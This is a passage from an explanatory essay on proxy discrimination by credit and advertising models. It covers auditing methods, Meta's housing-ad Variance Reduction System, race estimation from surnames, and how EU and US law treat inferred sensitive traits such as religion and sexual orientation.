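| Religion deleted | −8 | −25 | 6.5 points |
| Religion set to the average | 0 | −20 | 2 points |

Knowing members of the religion no longer lowers an applicant's score. The lender needs to know religion only for the borrowers in its training data, so it can score Ben without knowing his.

The remaining two points come from members' higher debts. The method does not remove this gap because debt predicts repayment even among people of the same religion. If members are in debt because landlords overcharge them, that debt will still count against them.

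The lender also loses some accuracy compared with using religion openly. Its scores are now nine points too high for the average member and one point too low for the average non-member. But Pope and Sydnor compare their method with banning the contentious variables, which would also discard the legitimate information those variables carry. With their method, the model can still use Ben's contacts if they reveal that his business partners are going bankrupt.

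The training data has to record religion accurately. If many members hid their religion from the lender, their contacts would still help predict it, and the model would again give those contacts some weight.

Similarly, Prince and Schwarcz suggest that one possible response to proxy discrimination is for the law to require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

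### Finding the part of a model that uses a proxy

An auditor often has to assess a model that someone else has already trained. Comparing approval rates may not be enough, because a lender can disguise what it's doing.

Suppose there are two districts with 100 applicants each. Everyone in the first belongs to the religion, and no one in the second does. In both, half the applicants are keen to borrow and half are barely interested. The lender approves the uninterested applicants in the first district and the keen ones in the second. Both groups have a 50% approval rate, but every member who is keen to borrow is refused.

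*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar example to argue for looking inside the model. The paper's program goes through the model's intermediate calculations, such as "does the applicant live in the first district?", and measures two things about each.

The first is its association with the trait. Writing X for the result of the calculation, this is

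1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A),

where H measures uncertainty. The result is 1 if X and A determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. The association has to run in both directions, because otherwise an applicant's whole file would count as a proxy whenever it predicted religion, and almost every model would fail.

The second is influence. To measure it, the program replaces the result of the calculation with a randomly chosen applicant's result, leaves everything else unchanged and checks how often the decision changes. In the example, half the replacements come from the other district, and each of those reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5, while the association is 1.

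If both numbers exceed chosen limits, the program reports proxy use, and a person decides whether it's acceptable. If it isn't, the program tries replacing nearby parts of the model with constants. It keeps the replacement that brings the proxy below the limits with the least loss of accuracy.

Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree trained on US census data without gender, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an approved loan. The tree's first question was about relationship status, with possible answers including "husband" and "wife". The repair kept this question but replaced a later one, about education, with a constant, which greatly reduced the influence of relationship status on the decision.

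In a second dataset, of Japanese credit applicants, the decision tree first checked whether the applicant was unemployed. Unemployment was more strongly associated with gender than the tree's final decisions were, but a lender could argue that it needs this information.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper, proves that the search finds every case that meets its definition. But the definition applies to one expression at a time, so it can miss many weak proxies that are influential only together, which is a serious gap for a model built on thousands of likes. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson extend the approach to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. Datta and colleagues left neural networks to future work. Their method also assumes the lender isn't trying to evade it.

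*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy discrimination by cause and effect. An analyst draws a graph of what causes what and decides which variables are proxies. The model passes if changing a proxy, and letting its effects change too, would not change the prediction.

Suppose joining a choir makes people spend an extra $40 a month on travel, and the lender's model deducts one point for every $10 spent on travel. Joining a choir then lowers their score by four points, even though the model has no field for choirs. The lender could cancel this effect by giving choir members four points back, which satisfies the causal definition. But if choir membership is a strong enough proxy for religion, Datta and colleagues' test could flag the correction itself, because the model now uses choir membership directly.

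The causal approach can work without breaking the model into parts, but it requires knowing the causes, which are hard to establish for social ties. A friend who defaults may have led Ben into debt, or the same factory closure may have hurt them both.

### Can blindness hurt the people it protects?

Both methods are meant to stop a trait from affecting decisions, but ignoring a trait can lead a lender to misjudge the people who have it. Suppose members of a religion avoid savings accounts because it forbids earning interest. Among applicants without such an account, 300 non-members have a 20% chance of default and 100 members have an 8% chance. A model that can't distinguish the two groups predicts 17% for all 400. If the lender refuses anyone above 10%, it turns away all 100 members, although 92 would have repaid. If the model used religion as an input, it would predict 8% for the members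 and the lender would approve them.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that even a decision-maker who cares about equality should use the trait to make predictions, and should address equality when setting the cut-off for each group. Once a lender has chosen an approval rate for each of two groups, it gets the most repayments by ranking people within each group as accurately as possible and approving those at the top.

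Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) criticize a common compromise, in which the lender uses the trait during training to equalize results but hides it from the model when making decisions. (Pope and Sydnor also hide the trait from the final decisions, but they don't try to equalize approval rates.) To raise members' approval rate, such a model may have to reward people who merely look like members. If 70 of 100 members and 90 of 900 non-members shop at a particular grocer, a bonus for shopping there goes to more non-members than members, and the other 30 members get nothing.

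Knowing the trait can also hurt the group, so the savings-account example doesn't settle the question. In the default example, a model that knows Ben is a member predicts a 12% risk for him, compared with 10.6% for one that relies on his contacts. Members would then need a more lenient cut-off to avoid being worse off. That would mean treating people with the same predicted risk differently because of their religion, which a strict ban on acting on the trait forbids and which carries its own legal risks.

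Keeping the system blind to the trait also has a practical advantage, because a manager who wants to refuse people of a particular religion can do so much more easily if their files record it. Predicting with the trait therefore makes most sense where someone outside the company can check how the company uses it.

### Meta's housing adverts

Meta has built a system that uses people's traits to correct who sees its housing adverts, under a settlement with the US government. The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint in 2018, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022, in its first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act.

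The Justice Department alleged that Meta used traits such as sex and race to predict which adverts would be relevant to whom. As a result, the department said, the people who saw a housing advert differed by sex and race from the people the advertiser had targeted. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, which the department said was the maximum penalty at the time. It also stopped using Special Ad Audiences, the tool that had reproduced a gender skew without using gender, for housing adverts.

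The main requirement was a new Variance Reduction System. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect who sees an advert even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or postcode.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more adverts count for more. The actual audience consists of those who see the housing advert. For each trait, the VRS calculates

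variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of eligible views − share of actual views|.

Suppose the eligible views are 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the actual views are 70%, 8%, 13% and 9%. The differences are 10, 7, 2 and 1 points, so the variance is 10%. That is the share of views that would have to move to other groups for the two audiences to match.

To move them, the VRS changes the advertiser's bids. Whenever Meta has space for an advert, it holds an auction in which each advert's value is

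bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

An advert with a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02 is worth 0.12, so it loses to one worth 0.13. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the advert's value rises to 0.14 and it wins.

The part of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives a representation of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but not the user's sex or race, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). It can steer an advert towards an underserved group only if the representation contains clues to who belongs to that group, so it relies on implicit inference to reduce unequal results.

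### Estimating race from a name and an address

Meta takes sex from users' profiles but has no record of their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Number living in this postcode, per 100,000 members of the group nationwide | Product | Estimate |
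|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 15% |
| Black | 45% | 6 | 2.70 | 82% |
| Other | 5% | 2 | 0.10 | 3% |

The surname alone slightly favours "White", but the postcode reverses this. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Meta then assigns a person to a group if the probability that they belong to it reaches 50%, so it treats an estimate of 51% the same as one of 99%.

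### Did the system work?

The settlement set targets for the share of housing adverts that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays to review its compliance, covers May to August 2024. These are its results for adverts with more than 1,000 views:

| Trait and variance limit | Required share of adverts | Reported share |
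|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its targets for adverts with at least 300 views. But Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so they are only partly independent.

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS themselves. They placed pairs of identical adverts, for things such as golf, a hair product and colleges, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing to switch it on. In all 18 pairs run for race, the variance was above 10% without the VRS and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

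Meta doesn't publish the make-up of the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it from the average audience of the adverts that used the VRS. This may make the VRS look somewhat better than it is, because it compares those adverts with their own average. However, the estimate closely matched the mix of people on the researchers' lists whom Meta could link to accounts.

With the VRS on, the adverts' audiences became more equal, but the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In one pair for the hair product, 202 fewer women and 126 fewer men saw the advert. Equalizing a housing advert's audience by showing it to fewer people in both groups doesn't help anyone find a home.

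Meta says it also uses the VRS for job and credit adverts, which the settlement doesn't cover. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, 55% to 60% of its views went to Black users, compared with 43% to 44% under the housing label and 60% to 65% without the VRS. The test used only one advert, but it suggests that Meta applies the system less strictly where no court requires it.

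The settlement's measure also has loopholes. It counts views instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal if the eligible views were split evenly. It also gives every advert the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% received about 79% of all views. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the adverts that get most of the views. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta does this.

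They also tried a simpler method, which splits the budget equally between Black women, Black men, White women and White men and runs a separate campaign for each. In most of their comparisons, this method reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The method also requires explicitly choosing who sees an advert by race and sex.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. In September 2026, a Meta help page archived by the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026) still listed housing as a special ad category. That category restricts how advertisers can target people, so the page doesn't show whether Meta still runs the VRS or meets the old targets.

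### Checking for a trait nobody recorded

Proxy-use detection, Pope and Sydnor's method and the VRS all need data on the trait, or at least an estimate of it. Errors in the estimates can make an inequality look smaller or larger than it is.

Suppose a housing advert reaches 20% of eligible Black users and 40% of eligible White users, a gap of 20 points. If 20% of the people labelled Black are really White, and 10% of those labelled White are really Black, the measured rates are 24% and 38%, a gap of 14 points. This assumes that mislabelled people see the advert as often as others of their actual race.

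That condition may fail because BISG uses addresses. Suppose half of 1,000 Black users live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where 10% of them see the advert, and the other half live in mostly White neighbourhoods, where 30% of them see it. If BISG labels the second half White, the measured rate for Black users is 10%, although the true rate is 20%. With 4,000 White users, all labelled correctly, the measured rate for users labelled White is about 39%, which makes the measured gap about 29 points.

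Guidehouse found in tests on artificial data that using a 50% cut-off affected the results, though it accepted this as standard practice. The reviewer also judges the VRS on the same estimates that the VRS is designed to equalize, so the system could meet a target partly by showing adverts to White people whom BISG labels Black. Imana and colleagues' test provides some reassurance because it didn't rely on BISG. They took people's race from North Carolina voter records and arranged their lists so that a viewer's region revealed it.

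Meta doesn't store the estimates in its user database, and it adds noise to the totals under differential privacy. Imana and colleagues question what this protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. Meta hasn't published ε, which controls how much noise is added, so an outside auditor who finds a discrepancy can't easily tell whether the noise caused it.

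Datta and colleagues accept that an auditor may have to infer a sensitive trait to check for its misuse, and argue that the different purpose justifies this. A ban on inferring would have to make an exception for such checks, as European law does in limited circumstances for bias testing. Someone would also have to keep the estimates from being used for other purposes, such as marketing.

The VRS covers only sex and race, although the Fair Housing Act also protects other traits, including religion and disability. The lender could check how it treats members of a small religion, without guessing anyone's faith, by asking a sample of applicants to volunteer their religion. If 100 of 2,000 volunteers were members and the lender had approved 30 of those 100, the margin of error on the members' approval rate would be about nine percentage points either way, even if the volunteers were representative.

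## Does data-protection law treat an inferred trait as sensitive?

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. An EU lender therefore needs an exception to record its customers' religion, even just to check its own decisions for bias. Gender and age, which researchers often infer, aren't on the list.

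"Processing" means almost anything an organization can do with data, such as collecting, storing, analysing or sharing it. Article 9 therefore restricts collecting a sensitive trait, inferring it and acting on it, but it doesn't ban unequal results.

The ban has ten exceptions. An organization may process special category data if, for example, the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data, or if a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. With ordinary personal data, a company can also rely on its own "legitimate interest", as long as the person's interests don't outweigh it. Article 9 has no such exception, so the lender can't rely on legitimate interest alone if a contact list or purchase record counts as special category data. The fine for a violation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

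A stored label such as "Catholic, 87% likely" is easier to classify as sensitive than a contact list, because the label names a religion while the list only allows someone to infer one. A narrow reading of Article 9 might cover the list only if the lender intends to infer religion from it, does infer it, or infers it correctly.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

The EU's Court of Justice held in *OT* (case C-184/20, 2022) that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner counts as processing special category (sensitive) data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from the name. The case arose when a man known as OT refused to file a declaration required by Lithuanian law. People who ran publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online.

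Data that indirectly reveal any of the sensitive traits in Article 9 can fall under its ban, although the article's wording could have supported a narrower reading. It covers data "revealing" religion or politics but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" may suggest a more direct link. The Court refused to give some traits weaker protection because of this difference in wording.

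A partner's name on a public website is an extreme case, since the inference is nearly certain and anyone can draw it. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the judgment leaves unclear how far companies must go in looking for possible inferences. A company that keeps its data private and forbids its staff to draw inferences might argue that its data aren't "liable" to reveal anything. The blog also says the judgment conflicts with existing guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities. Under those guidelines, video footage becomes special category data only when somebody uses it to deduce a sensitive trait.

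In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining people's accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps unless they consented. Those visits could include gay dating sites, political party sites and health sites. In the resulting case, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that collecting data about such visits and linking it to an account falls under Article 9 if the data can reveal a protected trait. This applies whether or not the company was trying to learn the trait, and whether or not the information is correct.

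The judgment adds that the revealed information may concern the user or *any other person*. So if Ben gives the lender explicit consent to analyse his contact list, his consent doesn't cover what the list reveals about his contacts. The exception for public data is limited in a similar way. Four of Ben's contacts have arguably made their own religion public by stating it on open profiles, but Ben hasn't made his public, and their disclosures don't count as his.

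The Court also read that exception narrowly for people's own clicks. Visiting a website doesn't make anything public, and pressing a like button makes the like public only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole batch.

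In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court of Justice held that customers' online orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though the medicines are only probably for the customers who order them. A German pharmacist had sold the medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued him for handling health data without customers' consent. Customers had entered their names, delivery addresses and the medicines they wanted. Only pharmacies may sell these medicines, but because they need no prescription, a customer could have bought them for a relative or for later use. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought the orders shouldn't count as health data because they allowed only hypothetical conclusions about anyone's health.

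A company can process special category data without intending to learn a sensitive trait, without anyone having inferred it, and even if the inference would be wrong.

But the Court hasn't said how probable a trait has to be for data that suggests it to count as special category data. In the earlier example, the chance that Ben shares a contact's religion rose from 55% to 82% when one more contact stated hers. If 82% is enough and 55% isn't, his contact list became special category data when she edited her profile. The lender could find this out only by calculating the probability, which is the inference that Article 9 restricts.

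It's also unclear how much outside information to take into account. Readers of the Lithuanian website needed only the partner's first name, and Meta already held the accounts it linked people's visits to. The lender has to look up the profiles of Ben's contacts to learn anything about his religion. A list of phone numbers might count as special category data because the lender *could* look up those profiles, or it might count only once the lender does so.

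### The Xandr fine

In October 2026, Norway's data-protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, for unlawfully processing data from Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. Xandr took part in real-time bidding, in which an app sends out details of a user and advertisers bid within a fraction of a second to show that user an advert. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), Xandr processed at least the fact that a person used Grindr, along with their advertising ID and IP address. The authority classified these as data concerning sexual orientation.

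Xandr could break the rule without training a model or drawing up a list of gay users, because the app's name was enough to suggest that a user was gay. Using an app is a relational proxy, like belonging to a group. Some users may be straight and curious, but under the Court's case law the company can't use that as a defence.

Xandr also had no valid consent. It had relied on the consent Grindr collected, which the authority found invalid. The authority held that each company involved must check for itself that consent is valid and covers what that company does. The fine was 92 million kroner, about €8.6 million. The decision came more than six years after the Norwegian Consumer Council and the campaign group noyb filed the complaint in 2020. *Privacy win* (2026), published by noyb, describes the decision as a major blow to the online advertising industry.

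The Grindr decision extends *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* only a little, since dating sites were among the examples in that case. Because Grindr's audience is defined by sexual orientation, a much better test of Article 9's scope would be an app for choir singers whose users mostly happen to belong to one church.

### Can the category have a limit?

Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that the law can't have a workable category of sensitive data. Models can infer religion from where people live and what they eat, and politics from what they buy, so combinations of ordinary data can produce sensitive data. "Determining which data should be classified as sensitive becomes nearly impossible," he writes. If a law treats all data that could reveal a sensitive trait as sensitive, it will cover nearly all personal data. If it ignores inferences, companies can avoid its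 protection by inferring traits they aren't allowed to ask about.

Solove adds that inference undermines consent, because nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to infer. Target's customers thought they were telling the shop only that they had bought soap and lotion, so they couldn't have agreed to reveal a pregnancy. He presents some AUCs as shares of correct answers, but his argument doesn't depend on those figures.

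The courts haven't yet had to decide when many weak signals together count as sensitive data. A partner's name, a pharmacy order and a gay dating app are all obviously connected to the trait, but most of the evidence in a profile is much weaker. In the earlier example of ten weak likes, the first one raises the probability that a man is gay only from 4.3% to about 5.5%, while all ten raise it to 38%. The record arguably becomes data concerning sexual orientation somewhere between one like and ten, but no single like makes the difference. The rule about mixed batches doesn't help here, because it covers batches that contain some item that is sensitive in itself.

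The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank attached to the law firm Hunton and supported by companies, wants a narrower category of sensitive data. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) recommends that Article 9 apply depending on "actual use, intent, and risk of harm", not merely because sensitive attributes are present. It argues that a very broad reading doesn't protect people better, because it diverts limited compliance resources from the risks that matter. This is a reasonable complaint about the pharmacy case, since most customers wouldn't object to a shop sending them the hay fever tablets they ordered, and another consent box wouldn't make them any safer.

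But a test based on intent would miss much of what Ben has to fear. A lender whose credit score tracks religion by accident doesn't intend to infer anyone's religion. It could keep using Ben's contacts, and the less it investigated its own model, the stronger its defence would be. A test based on the risk of harm could still catch this lender, if someone outside the company assessed the risk. How well CIPL's proposal would protect people therefore depends on whether a company would have to fail all three parts of the test or just one.

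### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are now reconsidering parts of the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed to simplify the EU's digital laws. A draft that leaked in November 2025 would have settled the dispute over inferences in the companies' favour. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, it would have limited Article 9's stronger protection to data that *directly* reveal a trait. Data such as visits to a health clinic or a political website would have lost this protection, while explicit statements such as "I am Muslim" would have kept it, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*.

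Under that wording, the partner's name in *OT* and the orders in *Lindenapotheke* would probably have become ordinary data. The change would also have protected the wrong people, because a customer who states her religion on a form would have kept the stronger protection, while Ben, who has never told the lender anything about his religion, would have lost it.

The Commission removed the change before it published its proposal later that month. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* reports that Anu Talus, the EDPB's chair, had called the change "concerning". After it was dropped, she said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

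The proposal did contain new exceptions for sensitive data, and Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* summarizes two that matter here. One would loosen Article 9 for developing and running AI systems. The other, in the EU's AI Act, would allow organizations to use sensitive data to detect and reduce bias. (Another would cover some uses of biometric data to confirm a person's identity.)

The exception for AI development is still under negotiation. Some member states disliked it, and in Council of the EU comments from March 2026, Latvia objected that a special rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The Council, which represents the member states, kept the exception but narrowed it. A June 2026 draft, Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), limits it to sensitive data that end up in a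 training set or a model "incidentally and residually". A developer would have to:

- take steps to keep such data out, for example by filtering them when it collects the data;
- remove any that it finds later;
- if removal is impossible or would take a disproportionate effort, prevent the data from influencing outputs or reaching third parties.

The draft excludes data that a system receives during use, and sensitive data that a developer needs for its purpose.

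The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary of the text, describes the same basic conditions. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

These conditions make sense for a list of patients that a program has accidentally copied from the web, but they are much harder to apply to inferences. Anna's sentence about her mother and the Sunday service can reveal the family's religion, so on the Court's reading it may be special category data, as may much of what people write. A developer can't find and delete all of it. Perhaps authorities will expect developers to remove only what is obvious, but they would then be applying the exception with a narrower definition of special category data than the Court's.

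The lender would have trouble relying on the exception too. It doesn't need to know anyone's religion to predict default, so it could call the religious information in its training data incidental. But if the contact lists themselves are special category data, the lender does need them, so the exception doesn't apply. Under the June draft, it also couldn't use the exception to score Ben, because he hands over his contacts while the system is in use.

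EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomed several of the Council's earlier decisions to drop proposed changes. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that member states had removed changes to the definition of personal data and to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But *The Digital Omnibus*, also by EDRi, warns that "dangerous risks remain".

The most bitter dispute is about a neighbouring clause, Article 88bis, which would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. That seems too strong, since companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's, as both KIberblick and the June draft say. People could also object under the GDPR's existing rules. noyb is more convincing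 when it says that these safeguards would apply anyway, so the Council has added little protection.

Legitimate interest can't justify processing special category data, so the Court's broad reading of Article 9 limits what Article 88bis would allow. If a history of likes reveals sexual orientation, a company would need another legal basis to train on it. Anyone who wants to make AI training easier would therefore have a reason to bring back the narrowing the Commission dropped.

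The European Parliament could still do that. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In early October the political camps were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). KIberblick expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The schedule may slip. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group.

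The bias-testing exception moved much faster because it was in a separate part of the package. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments have been in force since July.

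The AI Act had contained a similar exception from the start for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring systems. They could use special category data where this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't work. They also had to restrict access to the data and delete them once they had corrected the bias. The Commission wanted to extend the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them. Under an exception of this kind, the lender can check its approval rates by religion but can't share the data on religion with its marketing department.

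### Rules about a particular use

Other EU laws forbid particular uses of sensitive traits. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing users adverts based on profiling that uses special category data, even if the users consent.

In February 2024, EDRi and other organisations complained to the European Commission that advertisers could target LinkedIn users by the groups they had joined, and that membership of some groups could reveal traits such as sexual orientation or political opinions. In March, the Commission asked LinkedIn for information under the Digital Services Act. In June, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by group membership, though it didn't admit to breaking the law.

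LinkedIn's removal of targeting by group eliminated a relational proxy completely, even for groups with no connection to any sensitive trait. The remedy was easy to check because group targeting was a menu option. If a platform's own model learns from people's memberships which adverts they will click on, there is no such option to remove. Article 26(3) also takes its definition of sensitive data from Article 9, so on the Court's broad reading it might outlaw much of today's personalized advertising. LinkedIn withdrew the option before anyone had to decide whether it does.

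The AI Act comes closest to an outright ban on inferring sensitive traits. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has a narrow exception for police work and doesn't cover health. A company may not sell software that guesses from a photo whether a man is gay, but the ban doesn't cover a model that makes the same guess from his Facebook likes, even with an AUC of 0.88, because likes, like friends, purchases and writing, aren't biometric data. Lawmakers may have worried more about cameras because people can't easily hide their faces, though people also have little control over their friends' profiles.

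The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive may be the law that matters most to the lender. The directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using special category data or information from social networks to assess whether a consumer can repay. Lenders must still look at income and spending, so Ben's bank statement will continue to show the lender where he shops and which congregation he donates to. The lender will have to decide how much of the statement to give to its model.

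### Inferences in US state law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but some state privacy laws cover inferences. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects "consumer health data". This includes "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data" that a company derives from information unrelated to health in order to link a person with a health condition. Companies need consent to collect or share consumer health data, unless they need the data to provide something the person asked for. They need a signed authorization to sell it.

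Guidance from the state's attorney general gives a retailer's pregnancy prediction score, clearly a reference to Target's, as an example of protected data. The purchases behind such a score, such as unscented lotion, aren't automatically protected, so a shop can keep a record of them. The record comes under the law once the shop uses it to work out who is pregnant.

This test avoids much of the problem Solove describes, because a company can tell whether it's running a pregnancy model. It also fits explicit inferences much better than implicit ones. Here is how the different tests would treat the lender's files, supposing that each of them applied to religion:

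| Test | Contact list that nobody has analysed for religion | Stored label, "Catholic, 87% likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Can the data reveal the trait? (Court of Justice) | Probably sensitive | Sensitive |
| Do the data directly reveal it? (leaked EU draft) | Not sensitive | Probably not sensitive |
| Does the company use the data to link the person with the trait? (Washington) | Not sensitive | Sensitive |

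A credit score that happens to correlate with religion would probably fall outside the Washington test, since the lender uses the data to predict default, but the Court's test might well cover it.

California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a company draws them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, such as preferences or attitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a company what it knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, even those drawn from public records. The company may withhold trade secrets, but the attorney general distinguished these from the inferences themselves. The right to delete, however, seems to leave out inferences, because it covers information that a company collected "from" the person.

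Californians can also tell companies to limit their use of *sensitive* information, including data that reveal religion. But this right doesn't cover data that a company processes without aiming to infer a person's characteristics. Intent therefore matters in California, much as CIPL would like it to in Europe.

Neither state law would help Ben much if he lived there, because both exempt data covered by the federal financial privacy law. That data includes most of what a lender holds about its borrowers.

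### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt, two Oxford researchers, proposed a different approach in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law gives people some control over the data that go into an analysis but little over the conclusions that come out. Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or could damage someone's reputation and are hard to verify, but which companies use for important decisions. Before drawing such inferences, a company would have to explain:

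1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference that they thought unreasonable.

The proposal requires the company to justify its inferences, and nobody has to decide whether a contact list is "sensitive". If the lender deducts points because some of Ben's contacts have defaulted, it would have to defend judging people by their friends, show that the contacts help to predict repayment, and publish its error rates. The reliability requirement is useful in itself, because a company with an AUC of 0.88 might have to admit that only 35% of the people it flags have the trait.

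European law has since moved some way in this direction. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, an authority or a court has to weigh that claim against her right to an explanation. These judgments help people find out how a company reached a conclusion, but they don't require the company to show in advance that the conclusion is reasonable.

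The hardest part of the proposal is deciding what is "acceptable". Statistical reliability can be measured, but there is no such measure for whether a lender may judge Ben by his friends, and Wachter and Mittelstadt leave much of that question to regulators and industry standards. Someone who hides their sexual orientation may most fear a model that infers it correctly. An accurate inference easily passes the third test, so only the first two could protect them.

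Implicit inferences are a problem here too, because Ben has no stated guess to challenge. He could challenge the score as a whole, but he would need evidence of how the lender scores other members of the religion, and only the lender can gather it. When the lender does hold a label, Ben may have to reveal his real religion to prove the label wrong.

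## Does anti-discrimination law reach a proxy that nobody chose?

Ben may struggle to challenge a credit score under data-protection law if the score contains no stated guess about him. He doesn't need to find such a guess under anti-discrimination law, which starts from the lender's decisions. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and a few other grounds, but it is hard to say what counts as discrimination.

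### Intent and effect

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as the manager did when he charged members of a community association more. He would have broken the law even if he didn't dislike anyone and only wanted to cover a higher risk of default. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average, even though the employer's statistics were right.

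A model may deduct points for belonging to the same association only because membership predicts default. Ben then can't point to anyone who treated him differently because of his religion, so a law that bans only intentional discrimination may not help him.

Disparate impact doesn't require intent. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they had much to do with performing the jobs. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful regardless of the company's intent.

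Federal credit rules applied the same idea for decades under the name "effects test". It had three steps:

1. Does the practice hit a protected group disproportionately?
2. If so, does it meet a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could the lender reasonably meet that need as well with a less unequal practice?

Suppose an expert retrains the lender's model without the association and the grocer, with these invented results:

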